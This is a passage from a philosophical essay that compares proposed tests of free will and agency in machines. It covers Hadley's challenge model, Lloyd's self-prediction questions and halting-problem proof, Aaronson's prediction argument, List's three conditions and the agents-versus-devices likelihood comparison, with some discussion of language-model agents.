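Hadley's model starts with an ordinary decision-making program that has several goals with different weights. The program predicts what each option would lead to and chooses the one with the best total. In his example, an agent deciding whether to eat a second biscuit considers its hunger, how greedy it would look and whether it would spoil its dinner. Asking this agent "Could you do otherwise?" has no effect because the question has no bearing on any of its goals.

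Hadley then adds a goal called independence, which the agent satisfies by responding to a challenge to do otherwise. The agent must also be able to recognise a challenge. Suppose signing with its right hand is worth 10 points to the agent and signing with its left is worth 3, so it always uses its right hand. When someone challenges it to do otherwise, using its left hand also satisfies its desire for independence, which is worth another 9 points. The left hand now scores 12, so the agent switches. Its goals and the challenge completely determine this choice.

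With the same weights, the agent would fail the flame test if it lost 15 points by going near the flame, because the 9 points for independence would not make up for the loss. The result therefore depends on how much an examiner asks the agent to give up.

The agent can also challenge itself. It might look back over its past signatures, notice that it always uses its right hand, and try its left to see whether it can. It could then report truthfully that it usually uses one hand but can use the other. Hadley thinks that an agent capable of abstract thought, but without full knowledge of how it makes decisions, would develop the concept of free will to describe itself. Even without a shared language, an observer might notice signs of such self-testing, such as the alien moving its hand towards a flame, pulling it back sharply and then trying again.

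When Hadley says that this agent can do otherwise, he means that it would act differently if someone challenged it or if it challenged itself. He thinks ordinary people have never used "can do otherwise" to mean that an agent could act differently with every atom in the same place, and he doesn't use it that way either. Many incompatibilists do, and they would say that he is talking about something else.

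Of the four comparison systems, the thermostat and the bacterium fail because they cannot recognise a challenge. A chess program also fails, because telling it that it has no choice but to take the queen does not affect its search for the best move. Language-model agents are harder to judge.

Hadley proposes to test his model with cartoons, because an animator can vary a character's behaviour without changing its appearance. He predicts that if a character responds to challenges, audiences will say it could have done otherwise. Like Heider and Simmel's film, this experiment would show how viewers perceive a character, so it could not support his stronger claim that a computer with the added goal would actually have free will.

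His article in The Conversation also appears to contradict itself. He says he would take the alien's approach to the flame as evidence of free will because no robot would be programmed to do that, then explains how to program a computer to respond to such challenges. He can avoid the contradiction by saying that a robot with this program would have free will too. But then the test cannot show whether the visitor is a living being or a programmed machine.

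### Doing otherwise at random

In *A Model of Free Will for Artificial Entities*, Eric Sanchis (2018) explains doing otherwise by chance instead of by a desire for independence. In this model, an agent has free will if it can make a predictable choice and then immediately make another at random. The agent first selects an option by a regular procedure. A switch then either lets the choice stand or calls it into question, in which case the agent chooses again at random from the same options plus an "empty choice" of doing none of them.

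Sanchis's example is an agent that has to travel up to ten kilometres. It drives if it is raining, cycles if the sky is grey and walks if the weather is fine. On a sunny day it chooses to walk, but something such as a change of mood may activate the switch. The agent then chooses at random between walking, cycling, driving and staying where it is. If the four options are equally likely, it will still walk a quarter of the time, so the second choice may be the same as the first.

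Sanchis includes both predictable and random choices because a purely predictable agent would be like an accounting program, while a purely random one would be erratic. He also wants to exclude chess programs, to which McCarthy ascribed a minimal kind of free will. But a programmer could make a chess program meet Sanchis's definition by having it occasionally discard its best move and play any legal move at random. The program would play worse, and it is hard to see why it would be any freer. A thermostat that sometimes switched the heating on or off at random would also seem to meet the definition.

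Hadley has a similar objection to theories that base free will on quantum randomness and rational choice. A radioactive source connected to a simple processor would meet their requirements, but it is little more than a Geiger counter, which nobody thinks has free will. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026), the philosopher Christian List also considers Sanchis's conditions more demanding than necessary, and he denies that free will requires unpredictability.

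Unlike randomness, a desire for independence gives an agent a reason to do otherwise. If Sanchis's agent drives on a sunny day, its mood may explain why it reconsidered, but nothing it wants explains why it drove instead of cycling. Hadley's agent signs with its left hand to show that it can. This may be a silly reason, but it explains both when the agent acted and which hand it used.

An examiner could look for this difference by comparing how often an agent uses its left hand with and without a challenge. Hadley's agent would use it mainly when challenged, while Sanchis's would use it about equally often either way, unless challenges happened to affect its switch.

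### A contrary program and a calm reader

A motive for independence is also different from a rule that merely produces contrary behaviour. Consider a program with two lines:

1. If someone has predicted "right", print "left".
2. Otherwise, print "right".

A two-line program prints "right" unless someone predicts "right", in which case it prints "left". It passes Hadley's test if changing its behaviour in response to a challenge is enough. *Uncomputability and free will* (2012) describes an agent that believes a prediction about itself and falsifies it by deliberately doing the opposite. The program also falsifies predictions, but it doesn't believe or want anything. Anyone who knows its rule and the prediction it received can work out what it will print.

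Hadley could reply that the program is not an independent agent in his sense, because it has no competing goals for independence to outweigh. He would be right, but then a system can pass his test without being organised as his model requires. An examiner could test for competing goals by using challenges that an agent would lose more by accepting than others. Hadley's agent would accept some and refuse others, whereas the program has nothing to lose. But a longer program could contain a list of challenges to refuse.

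The examiner could also challenge the program to stop contradicting people. To break its habit, the program would have to do what someone predicted. A contrary child could do this once, but the program cannot. Its programmer could add a third line to handle this challenge, and the examiner would then have to discover the new rule and find a way to challenge it.

People can fail the test even though they are free. Suppose a woman is reading beside a fire when a visitor tells her that she cannot help avoiding the flames and dares her to put her hand near them. She declines. A single refusal proves little, since she may value her independence but value her hand more. But suppose she also ignores harmless challenges for years because she has no wish to prove anything. Hadley predicts that people will see an agent without a desire for independence as lacking free will, but they would more probably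 admire this woman's self-control.

She might reach towards the fire at once to rescue a letter. That would show that she responds to reasons, which is enough for freedom on one influential compatibilist account. She does not regard a dare as a good reason, so ignoring one is weak evidence against free will. A teenager who cannot resist a dare would do much better on Hadley's test, although this is evidence of poor self-control, and anyone who knew about it could get him to do almost anything.

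### A language model told to be contrary

Hadley acknowledges in The Conversation that only a fairly sophisticated program could recognise a challenge, and that inventing challenges for itself would be harder still. A language model can recognise many challenges in ordinary conversation. Suppose a developer instructs one to do the opposite of whatever users predict, so when a user predicts that it will reply in English, it replies in French. It defies the user only because the developer told it to. If it stops doing so when the developer deletes the instruction, there is little reason to think it wants independence.

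A model without this instruction might still write a deliberately bad poem when a user challenges it to, but it might only be doing as the user asked. To check, the user could tell it to write well, as it always does, and add that it has to obey. An obedient model would write a good poem, while one that wanted to show its independence might write a bad one. But a bad poem would not settle the question, because the model might be copying defiant people in its training text.

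A motive may still count if a developer supplied it, since Hadley's agent also gets its desire for independence from a programmer. It matters more whether the motive lasts when the instructions change and competes with the model's other aims. Better evidence would be an agent that, without being told to be contrary, sometimes tried an unusual method to see whether it could, and stopped when this began to harm its work.

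Hadley ends his article in The Conversation by saying he doubts that he wants his own computer to exercise free will. His test gives him good reason for this doubt, because a machine that would put its hand near a flame to prove its independence might do other harmful things if someone dared it to.

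## Lloyd's four questions: whether a system can predict its own decisions

Hadley's test needs an examiner to issue the challenges. Seth Lloyd (2012), in *A Turing test for free will*, designed one that a system gives itself. It has four yes-or-no questions:

1. Am I a decider?
2. Do I make my decisions using recursive reasoning?
3. Can I simulate, at least in part, my own behaviour and that of other deciders?
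4. Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

A decider is anything that takes in information, uses it to reach a decision and issues that decision, so a thermostat is one. Recursive reasoning means any process that a digital computer could in principle simulate. Lloyd counts human thought as recursive reasoning because brains obey the laws of physics and computers can in principle simulate the known laws.

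A system passes by answering yes, yes, yes and no. Lloyd concludes that a system that passes honestly is likely to believe it has free will, not that it has free will. He says that compatibilists can take his results to justify a central feature of free will, while incompatibilists can take them to explain a central illusion. He is content to let the system grade itself because the answer matters mainly to that system.

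The fourth question, whether a system can predict its own decisions, is only a check. Lloyd thinks he can prove that deciders cannot in general do this, so he says that anyone who answers yes to all four questions is lying.

### Programs that may never stop

The proof adapts a result that Turing published in the 1930s. Some computer programs eventually stop and others run forever. A program that prints the numbers from 1 to 10 will stop. A program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes will stop if it finds one, but mathematicians don't know whether one exists. The halting problem is to find a single method that correctly determines, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop.

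Turing proved that no method can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose there were such a method, called H. A programmer could use it to write a program, C, that takes the text of any program and uses H to work out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. If H's answer is that the program would stop, C runs for ever. If H's answer is that the program would run for ever, C stops. Now give C its own text. If H's answer is that C will stop, C runs for ever, and if H's answer is that C will run for ever, C stops. H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

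Running a program and waiting does not solve the problem, because a program that has not stopped after a billion steps might stop on the next step or never stop.

Lloyd treats a decider as a program that receives a yes-or-no problem and answers yes, answers no or never answers. No method can always predict which of these will happen, because it would solve the halting problem. This holds even if the deciders use random numbers or quantum mechanics. For the same reason, deciders must sometimes fail to predict their own decisions.

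### Predicting a decision before the deadline

Real deciders do not have unlimited time. Lloyd gives the example of a dog that has to fight if she has not decided to flee by a certain moment. He therefore adds a deadline, *T*, measured in computing steps, and counts no answer by the deadline as a no. Anyone can then predict the decision by running the decider until the deadline, but this leaves open whether some method could always produce the answer sooner.

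To show that none could, Lloyd uses a technique that Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. Number all the possible deciders and all the problems. Let *f*(*d*, *k*) be the answer that decider *d* gives to problem *k* by the deadline, and suppose that a program can compute *f* for every decider and every problem within time *T*. The supposition leads to a contradiction:

1. Define *g*(*k*) as the opposite of *f*(*k*, *k*). To answer problem 5, for example, *g* works out what decider 5 would answer to problem 5 and gives the opposite answer.
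2. Reversing an answer takes almost no time, so if a program can compute *f* within time *T*, a program can compute *g* within time *T* too.
3. This makes *g* one of the deciders that answer by the deadline, so it has a number in the list. Call that number *g* as well.
4. Since *f* predicts every decider correctly, *f*(*g*, *g*) must equal *g*(*g*).
5. But by definition, *g*(*g*) is the opposite of *f*(*g*, *g*).

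A small table with invented answers shows why mathematicians call this a diagonal argument.

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **Yes** | No | Yes |
| Decider 2 | No | **No** | Yes |
| Decider 3 | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
| *g* | No | Yes | No |

The answers in bold lie on the diagonal, and *g* reverses each of them. Its answer therefore differs from decider 1's on problem 1, from decider 2's on problem 2, and so on down the list, however long it is. This means *g* cannot be any of the listed deciders, but it would have to be one of them if *f* were fast enough.

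### What the proof leaves open

It follows that no general method predicts every decision faster than the decider makes it, though some individual decisions can still be predicted faster. Suppose a decider adds the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one at a time and answers yes if the total is even. Anyone who knows that the numbers from 1 to *n* add up to *n*(*n* + 1)/2 can calculate the total, 500,000,500,000, almost at once and predict that the answer will be yes.

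Lloyd acknowledges that some deciders are always predictable and that all of them are predictable some of the time. In his own example, he and his wife went to lunch for years at Josie's, a restaurant in Santa Fe. He would study the menu for a long time, feel that anything was possible, and then order the half plate of chiles rellenos. His wife always knew he would. She didn't have to simulate his deliberations, because she could remember what he had ordered before.

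Lloyd could have used the same evidence to predict his own order, which exposes an ambiguity in his fourth question. If it means "Can I always predict my decisions?", the proof supports answering no, but it supports the same answer for every system that can honestly answer yes to the first three questions. If it means "Can I ever predict my decisions?", most people should answer yes. For example, an honest official can know that she will refuse a bribe tomorrow.

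### Thermostats, operating systems and a device that cheats

The thermostat fails the test because, with only two internal states, it is too simple to simulate itself or anything else. A bacterium presumably fails for the same reason. A chess program is harder to classify. It partly simulates its own behaviour by working out moves it might make later in the game, but it cannot simulate deciders in general, which Lloyd's explanation of the third question requires.

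Lloyd thinks the operating system of a computer or smartphone meets all the criteria. It decides which programs run and how much memory each one gets. It needs memory too, so it has to keep track of itself as well as the other programs. With enough memory, it could simulate any other computer. In an imaginary interview, the operating system says that it cannot know its decisions until it has run its algorithms, and it crashes when asked whether it makes them of its own free will.

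An operating system may be unable to predict its own decisions, but nothing in the job of allocating memory would lead it to form a belief about free will. Lloyd says that programmers could make operating systems answer questions about themselves, but they would then also have to give the systems some notion of freedom. In places, he goes further than his official conclusion and writes as if a system that met the criteria would have free will, not just believe that it did.

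People can also fail to predict the outcome of their own thinking without feeling free. Someone multiplying 17 by 24 in her head doesn't know the answer until she reaches 408, but she doesn't feel that the answer is up to her. Blum and Blum (2022), in *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Free Will*, disagree with Lloyd that unpredictability produces the feeling of freedom. They attribute it to recognising that there are choices and that selecting one will take further deliberation. This explanation fits the multiplication example better because, unlike Lloyd with his menu, she has no alternatives to choose from.

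Lloyd also considers a very simple device wired to answer yes, yes, yes and no to any four questions. He says that nobody has to believe it, and that systems that cheat hurt only themselves. This is a reasonable reply if the test is for the system's own benefit. But it makes the answers useless to anyone else, who would have to find out independently whether the device could simulate itself.

Researchers have begun to test whether language models can predict their own decisions. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) sets out tasks in which a model must name the first, second or third word of an answer before giving it, or predict what it will conclude about an ethical dilemma after reasoning step by step. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with what they did in nine evaluations. The correlation was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship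 and 1 a perfect one. Showing a model the exact test items raised the correlation to 0.24, but its answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted its own behaviour just as well, with a correlation of 0.28.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more favourable result, in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did better than other models trained to predict it. Critics answer that models are best at predicting models similar to themselves, and a model is most similar to itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports mixed evidence that models have privileged access to their own states.

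If Blandfort and Pawar are right, a language-model agent can honestly answer no to the fourth question because its self-knowledge is poor, not because of Lloyd's proof. The proof sets a limit that would apply even to a decider with excellent self-knowledge, and these models fall far short of that limit. The same finding makes it harder for the agent to answer yes to the third question.

The agent could compensate by sending its task to a second copy of the same model. If identical inputs always produced identical outputs, the copy would predict the agent's decision perfectly. On the same hardware, the prediction would take as long as making the decision. But an engineer with a faster computer could run the copy and get the answer before the agent did.

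### John the cook

Lloyd's argument resembles an earlier one by the physicist Stephen Wolfram, who suggested that human wills appear free because there is no shortcut to working out what a brain will do. The logician Selmer Bringsjord objected that a will may appear free without being free. Krumm and Müller start from this objection in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* (2021) and look for a feature that would bear on whether a will is actually free.

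Krumm and Müller imagine a cook called John who knows how to make thousands of breakfasts. One morning he remembers his late wife, who was Canadian, and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. The night before, scientists scanned his brain and his apartment in perfect detail and locked the data in a safe with a powerful computer, which has been simulating him. If the computer also arrives at the omelette, they argue, whether it does so half an hour before breakfast or some time afterwards should make no difference to whether John chose freely. If they are right, Lloyd's proof about speed is irrelevant to whether a choice is free.

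Krumm and Müller think it matters more how the computer reached its answer. If it used a method that had nothing to do with John's thoughts, he might reasonably worry that they had not mattered. But perhaps any computer that reproduced his choices would have to contain something corresponding to his memory of his wife. John could then regard himself as the source of the choice, if he identified himself with this pattern of thoughts and feelings rather than with the matter in his apartment. They call this computational sourcehood.

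A universal machine can reproduce the output of any program from a description of it. They conjecture that, for most programs, it can do this only by simulating the program step by step. There are exceptions. For example, if a program calculates an enormous prime number and then prints nothing, a universal machine could recognise this and print nothing straight away.

It is hard to say when one machine contains a simulation of another. An investigator needs a way to translate the first machine's state into the second's. If she may use any translation, even a clock that only counts steps will seem to simulate every program, because the translation can compute the program's state from the step count. If she may use only simple translations, she will miss a machine that simulates a program but encrypts most of what it stores. Krumm and Müller suggest that the translation should preserve structure,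 so that similar states of the program correspond to similar states of the machine. They could not define "similar" rigorously, and they leave the conjecture unsettled.

Even a proof of the conjecture would not distinguish agents from other programs, because the conjecture is about most programs, which would include many that nobody would call agents, such as a program that models the weather. Sourcehood might explain how John's thoughts can be the source of what he does, but an investigator would first have to know that John has thoughts.

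### Predictions in sealed envelopes

John's safe raises the possibility that someone else could predict a decision, which worries Aaronson more than self-prediction does. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, points out that arguments like Lloyd's do not rule out one person, Alice, predicting another, Bob. Alice needs only slightly more computing power than Bob. For instance, a program that takes *n*^2.0001 steps can simulate any program that takes *n*² steps. She must not tell Bob her prediction in advance, since he might defy it, but she can seal it in an envelope for him to open afterwards. If her predictions were reliable, Aaronson thinks reading them afterwards would probably change how Bob saw himself as much as hearing them beforehand.

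Aaronson therefore looks for physical obstacles to prediction. Perhaps Alice could never learn enough about Bob's brain without destroying it. Aaronson proposes replacing the question of whether people have free will with the question of how accurately a machine that obeyed the laws of physics could predict them. He compares this to how Turing replaced a question about thinking with one about a game.

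Determinism alone does not trouble him, because it can be an empty claim. Someone could always say that God has an encyclopedia listing every future event, and no discovery would refute this. A working prediction machine, however, would have practical consequences. If it responded to every situation exactly as Bob would, no test could distinguish it from a second Bob. People could then travel to Mars by sending a description that a machine there would use to rebuild them, and someone would have to decide what to do with the originals.

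Aaronson distinguishes weak from strong compatibilism. Weak compatibilists hold that a person can have free will in a universe governed by mathematical laws. Strong compatibilists hold that a person could have free will even if a machine predicted all their choices and they could check its predictions afterwards. Aaronson's view is compatible with weak compatibilism but not with strong compatibilism.

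Modest success at predicting people's choices does not bother him. He once wrote a program that used simple patterns to predict whether a user would next press G or H, with about 70 per cent accuracy. In a brain-scanning experiment he discusses, researchers predicted which of two buttons people would press at least four seconds in advance, with about 60 per cent accuracy. He thinks that something like 99 per cent accuracy would be disturbing, and that nobody yet knows whether physics allows it.

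In Aaronson's sense, a language-model agent is not free, because engineers can copy its program exactly. Making some of its choices at random would not make it free, since he also counts a system as mechanical if an outsider can calculate accurate probabilities for what it will do. A bacterium might be free in this sense if physics prevented anyone from learning its exact state. It would be odd to call the bacterium more of an agent than the language model for that reason, so this kind of freedom is a poor guide to agency, even if it matters for free will.

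### Predictable choices

List denies that free will requires unpredictability. His example in *Can AI systems have free will?* is that he dislikes alcoholic drinks and always chooses a non-alcoholic one in restaurants. His friends can predict this because they know his preferences, but he still faces a choice each time and could order something else. An agent may be predictable because it chooses for reasons that other people understand.

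Scientific American's *Free Will and Quantum Clones* makes a similar objection to a game Aaronson proposed, in which a judge questions a person and a computer model of that person's brain and tries to tell them apart. A very short program could reproduce the answers of a toddler who is going through a phase of saying no to everything, even though she says no to exercise her will.

Aaronson accepts that being predictable is different from lacking freedom, and he could accept both examples. List's friends can predict his drinks but not everything he will say over dinner, and nobody knows when the toddler will stop. But if an outsider could predict a system completely, in practice as well as in principle, Aaronson doesn't see why anyone would still call it free instead of admitting that they now understood how it worked.

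List would presumably answer that the machine had only predicted his choices, not made them. On his account, a complete description of the mechanism does not rule out an explanation in terms of an agent's goals. The restaurant example does not prove this, because it involves only one habit, but it does show that a particular choice can be both predictable and free. If anything, the friends' predictions are evidence that List has stable preferences. Someone who ordered at random would be harder to predict, but her orders would be weaker evidence of what she wanted.

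Lloyd's test is a weak criterion of agency, though he never claimed it was one. A thermostat can truthfully answer yes to the first question, and almost anything that obeys known physics can truthfully answer yes to the second. The fourth question excludes no honest system if it is about predicting every decision, but it excludes most people if it is about predicting at least one, because they can predict some of their decisions.

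Only the third question, whether a system can simulate itself, usefully distinguishes between systems. Self-simulation makes a more sophisticated kind of agency possible. For example, an addict who gives his wages to a friend on payday can prevent a decision to buy heroin only because he has predicted it. But self-simulation is not necessary for agency, since a rat that can't simulate itself can still press a lever because it wants food.

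## Thermostats and chess programs: when goals explain more than mechanism

List's friends can predict what he will drink without knowing anything about his brain. They assume he has read the menu, wants something without alcohol and will order accordingly. This is the intentional stance, and Dennett thought it explained what an agent is. To use it as a test, an investigator checks whether treating a system as having beliefs and desires explains its behaviour better than a description that leaves them out. The investigator doesn't need to challenge or question the system.

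Dennett compared the intentional stance with two other methods of prediction. Someone who takes the physical stance works from the laws of nature and what a thing is made of, which is the best way to predict where a falling stone will land. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that a thing will work as its makers intended. She can set an alarm clock for seven and expect it to ring then, even if she doesn't know what is inside it. Someone who takes the intentional stance works out what the system ought to believe in its situation and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants. If she leaves her queen undefended against a chess program, she can predict that it will take the queen, even if she has never seen its code.

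### A definition or a sign of agency

In a passage that List quotes in *Can AI systems have free will?*, Dennett defines an intentional system as anything whose behaviour people can predict "usefully and voluminously" by taking this stance. On this view, once the predictions succeed, there is no further question about whether the system really has beliefs and desires.

List thinks this makes agency seem to depend too much on the observer, so he claims only that explanatory success is evidence of agency. If people can explain a system well by treating it as an agent, and especially if they can't explain it well in any other way, that is evidence that it really is one. Similarly, physicists' success in explaining things by gravity is evidence that gravity exists. A driving licence is also good evidence that someone can drive, though the ability to drive doesn't consist in having a licence.

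List's and Dennett's views differ when the evidence is misleading. Children at a puppet show predict quite well what a puppet will do by supposing that it wants the sausages. On List's view, they have some evidence that the puppet is an agent until they see the puppeteer. Dennett could answer that attributing the wants to the puppeteer predicts far more, including what happens when she puts the puppet down. Maier, in *Artificial Intelligence and Free Will*, uses marionettes to argue that a model of a system as choosing between options must be true, not just useful. A dolphin itself determines which route it takes, unlike a marionette, whose movements someone else controls.

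### Three conditions for free will

List also uses the intentional stance to look for free will. In his account, a system has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. **Intentional agency.** It acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. **Alternative possibilities.** It has different courses of action to choose from.
3. **Causal control.** Its beliefs, desires and intentions are the difference-making causes of what it does.

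These conditions are meant to fit distinctions that judges already draw. Someone who plans a crime normally meets all three, but someone who does the same damage while sleepwalking does not.

List defines a belief as a representation of how things are, and a desire as a representation of a state to bring about or a ranking of such states. Neither definition requires a brain, so a machine could have both. Critics object that a language model may give inconsistent answers when users reword a question, which suggests that it has no stable belief on the matter. List cites a reply by Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who argue that accurate beliefs might help a model predict text, so it could have acquired some in training. They treat this as largely an empirical question.

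List argues that the requirement of alternatives follows from the way people explain actions by goals. A political scientist who explains why a man voted for a certain party assumes that he had several parties to choose from, evaluated them and chose one based on that evaluation. The explanation would make no sense if he had had only one option. Dennett sometimes denied that free will requires alternatives. He pointed to Martin Luther, who supposedly told the church authorities that he could do no other than stand by his criticisms. People still regard Luther's stand as free. List answers that Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do.

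For a mental state to be the difference-making cause of an action, two counterfactuals must be true:

1. If the person did not have the mental state, they would not perform the action.
2. If the person had the mental state in other similar circumstances, they would also perform the action.

List's example is raising his arm to vote "yes" in a committee. Without the intention to vote "yes", he would have kept his arm down. With the same intention on a slightly different occasion, he would have raised it again. But if a few neurons had fired differently, he would probably still have intended to vote "yes" and raised his arm, so the vote did not depend on the exact state of his brain. The intention is therefore the more informative cause, even though his brain did move his arm.

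An investigator could try this on a delivery robot that stores its destination address. If she changes the stored address from number 5 to number 9, the robot goes to number 9. If she instead swaps the battery or blocks the pavement, it still finds its way to number 5. The stored address is therefore a difference-making cause of where the robot goes, and the battery's exact voltage is not.

### Alternatives in a deterministic machine

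According to List, whether a system is deterministic can depend on the level at which someone describes it, even if the system is a computer program that follows fixed rules and so seems to have only one possible next step.

Suppose a drinks robot can be in either of two exact internal states, *a*₁ and *a*₂. It always makes tea after *a*₁ and coffee after *a*₂, so each exact state has only one successor. But suppose both states amount to the same beliefs and goals, such as believing that a guest is thirsty and wanting to serve a hot drink. Described in those terms, they are a single state, which either tea or coffee can follow. The robot is deterministic at the level of its circuits and indeterministic at the level of its beliefs and goals, and both descriptions are correct.

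The same is true of a tossed coin. The description "someone tossed it" leaves both results possible, although the coin's exact spin and speed settle which one occurs. List does not have to call the coin free, because it has no goals. An incompatibilist will object that the robot is only ever in one exact state, so the second possibility belongs to the description and not to the robot. List answers that questions about what an agent can do belong to the level at which there are agents. A complete description of the robot's circuit states includes no agents or options, so he thinks it is the wrong place to look for them.

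His own restaurant example raises a different difficulty. If a description of his state of mind includes a firm dislike of alcohol, and this dislike settles what he orders, then the description allows only one kind of drink, even at the level of beliefs and desires. He can reply that his dislike explains why he passed over the wine, and that it can explain this only if the wine was an option. That is a reasonable answer, but it relies on how people explain choices rather than on the argument about levels.

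### Why List excludes the thermostat and the chess program

List denies free will to thermostats and chess programs, although both seem to fit the three conditions. A thermostat can be described as believing that the room is too cold, wanting it to be warmer and choosing to switch on the heating. A chess program considers every legal move and picks the one that best serves its aim. But List would attribute free will only where treating a system as a choosing agent is clearly better than any other explanation, and he thinks other explanations do just as well here. The thermostat can be explained as a mechanical switch, and the chess program as a deterministic system in which each position on the board leads to exactly one next position.

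Explaining behaviour without mentioning goals works better for a thermostat than for a chess program. "If the room is below 20 degrees, switch on the heating" describes the thermostat completely and mentions no aim. A chess program has no equally short description. Nobody could list its reply to every position, because there are more than 10⁴⁰ positions. An engineer would have to give the rule that produces the replies, which is to compare the available moves and play the one that scores best. List concedes in a note that an explanation that has to refer to the program's objective may not have eliminated choice. Maier, whose account of free will is close to List's, reaches the opposite verdict on AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. He argues that it appears to face a range of moves and choose among them, and he finds no good reason to doubt that it does.

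List adds that if a system is too complex for anyone to explain without mentioning goals, people may attribute free will to it as they do to human beings. One objection is that a machine's free will would then depend on other people's ignorance. If an engineer worked out the mechanism, the machine would lose its free will even though nothing in it had changed. It might also have free will for its users but not for its designers. Proudfoot's account of Turing has a similar problem when a teacher learns how her pupil works.

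List can reply that the engineer's discovery changes only the evidence, and that the machine either was or wasn't an agent all along. This is a good reply if he keeps to the evidential claim. But he also writes that a system "counts as having free will" in a pragmatic sense if there are good reasons to explain it this way, which sounds more like a definition.

It also helps his case that being unable to predict a system from its physics is not enough to justify explaining it by goals. The explanation also has to succeed, and for most complicated things it doesn't. Nobody can work out next month's weather from the physics of the atmosphere, but supposing that a storm wants to reach the coast does not help either.

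The best defence of List's view appeals to causal control. Changing the address stored in the delivery robot changes where it goes, even if an engineer knows every number inside it. But a thermostat also has a state that makes a difference, since the heating comes on when its reading is too low and stays off otherwise, whatever the exact arrangement of the atoms in its sensor. List would have to say that a temperature reading is too simple to be a belief. That may well be right, but then the thermostat fails because it represents so little, not because its behaviour can be explained mechanically.

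### Voyager and a fictional drone

The philosopher and psychology researcher Frank Martela argued in 2025 that some existing machines already meet List's conditions. His main example, according to Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*, is Voyager, a language-model agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and he also uses Spitenik, an imaginary assassin drone. Such agents set themselves goals, break them into steps and adjust the steps when something goes wrong. Martela claims that nobody can understand or predict them without assuming that they have goals, face alternatives and act on their intentions.

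Explaining Voyager's behavior by its goals does seem useful. If Voyager needs iron for a tool, an observer can predict that it will look for iron, and that it will try elsewhere if the first place has none. She could not predict this by reading the language model's parameters. But Martela's further claim, that this is the only viable explanation, is doubtful. Someone who takes the design stance can also explain much of what Voyager does, by saying that one component proposes a task, the language model works out the steps, and the results go back to the model. The design stance doesn't predict which task will come next, but the intentional stance may not either, unless the observer already knows what Voyager is trying to achieve.

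Spitenik adds little, because a writer can stipulate how an imaginary drone behaves. Maier mentions drones and marionettes as things that people can usefully model as making choices although they are not agents. He was perhaps thinking of drones with human pilots. If so, he and Martela may agree that it matters who controls the drone, which an observer on the ground might not be able to tell.

Martela attributes functional free will to these agents, but does not claim that they have physical free will, in which intentions would alter physical chains of cause and effect. List rejects the distinction, worrying that it makes functional free will sound inferior. On his account, free will exists only at the level of agents, so there is no physical kind to compare it with. List is also more cautious than Martela about existing machines, and says he aims to set out the criteria, not to declare that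 any current system meets them.

Many of these systems do nothing until someone gives them a task. List compares a waiting system to a hibernating animal, whose agency is only dormant. He claims that a system exercises free will while it is making choices, even if it does nothing for long periods in between. In his view, a telephone does not become free when its owner installs the right application. The free will belongs to the system that makes the choices, and the telephone is the hardware that runs it, as a brain is for a person.

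### Free will without feelings or blame

List treats consciousness as neither necessary nor sufficient for free will. Consciousness involves a first-person point of view, whereas an outsider can describe a system's goals, options and control over its actions. A philosophical zombie, which works and behaves just like a person but feels nothing, would meet all three of List's conditions. A passive "experience machine" that had feelings but never did anything would meet none of them. Maier imagines someone whose movements and thoughts all come from an outside controller, but who can still see yellow or feel pain.

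Companies are a less fanciful example. Economists explain a company's higher prices by its pursuit of profit, without having to suppose that the company feels anything. List thinks that suitably organised companies are agents that make choices and arguably have free will.

Some philosophers hold that nothing can have beliefs or desires without being conscious. If they are right, a zombie does not even meet the condition of intentional agency. List does not try to refute them, but he prefers definitions that assume as little as possible, so that people can study free will and consciousness separately and then ask how they are connected. This is sensible for research, but his concept may leave out part of the everyday one he hopes to capture, since the people Nahmias and colleagues questioned associated free will with feelings.

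He separates free will from moral responsibility for a different reason. Asking whether a system can choose is part of describing and explaining it, but whether anyone may blame it is a moral question that depends on whether it can think in moral terms. Great apes plausibly have goals, options and control but largely lack that ability. A machine that could choose whether to open a dam might likewise not understand why flooding a village would be wrong. On this view, free will is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility. Martela agrees that it is not sufficient, but also says that responsibility may move from the developer to the AI agent.

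Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders reached almost the opposite position in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They argued that an artificial system could be a moral agent without free will or mental states. They proposed three criteria for being an agent:

- **Interactivity:** the system and its surroundings can act on each other.
- **Autonomy:** the system can change its own state without a direct response to something outside it.
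- **Adaptability:** its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

An ordinary thermostat is interactive but not autonomous, because it switches only when the temperature or the dial changes. It is not adaptable either, because use never alters its rule. A chess program with fixed rules is interactive, and autonomous while it searches for a move, but not adaptable. A language-model agent that keeps notes on what has worked meets all three criteria if an investigator counts the notes as part of the agent. If she considers only the trained model, whose parameters stay the same while it works, it is not adaptable. Floridi and Sanders accept this consequence and hold that whether something is an agent depends on the level of analysis.

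Floridi and Sanders disagree with List partly over words. They thought free will would require special internal states that only humans, and perhaps superhuman beings, have. But they also wrote that artificial agents could have acted differently if they had chosen differently, and could have chosen differently. List thinks this is most of what free will is.

### Weighing an agent against a device

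List asks whether an explanation by goals is clearly superior but gives no way to measure how much better it is. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) had already proposed one in *Agents and Devices*. They define a device as something an observer describes directly by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent as something the observer describes by the goal it pursues. The observer then compares how probable each description makes the observed behaviour.

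Suppose that a robot has to choose between two branches in a maze, one of which leads to a charger. An experimenter rearranges the maze ten times, so that the robot cannot succeed by repeating the same turns, and it takes the branch towards the charger every time. The agent hypothesis is that the robot wants to reach the charger but makes occasional mistakes, which gives each correct turn a probability of 0.9. The device hypothesis is that the robot turns without regard to the charger, which gives each correct turn a probability of 0.5. The evidence favours the agent hypothesis by:

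(0.9/0.5)¹⁰ = 1.8¹⁰ ≈ 357 to 1

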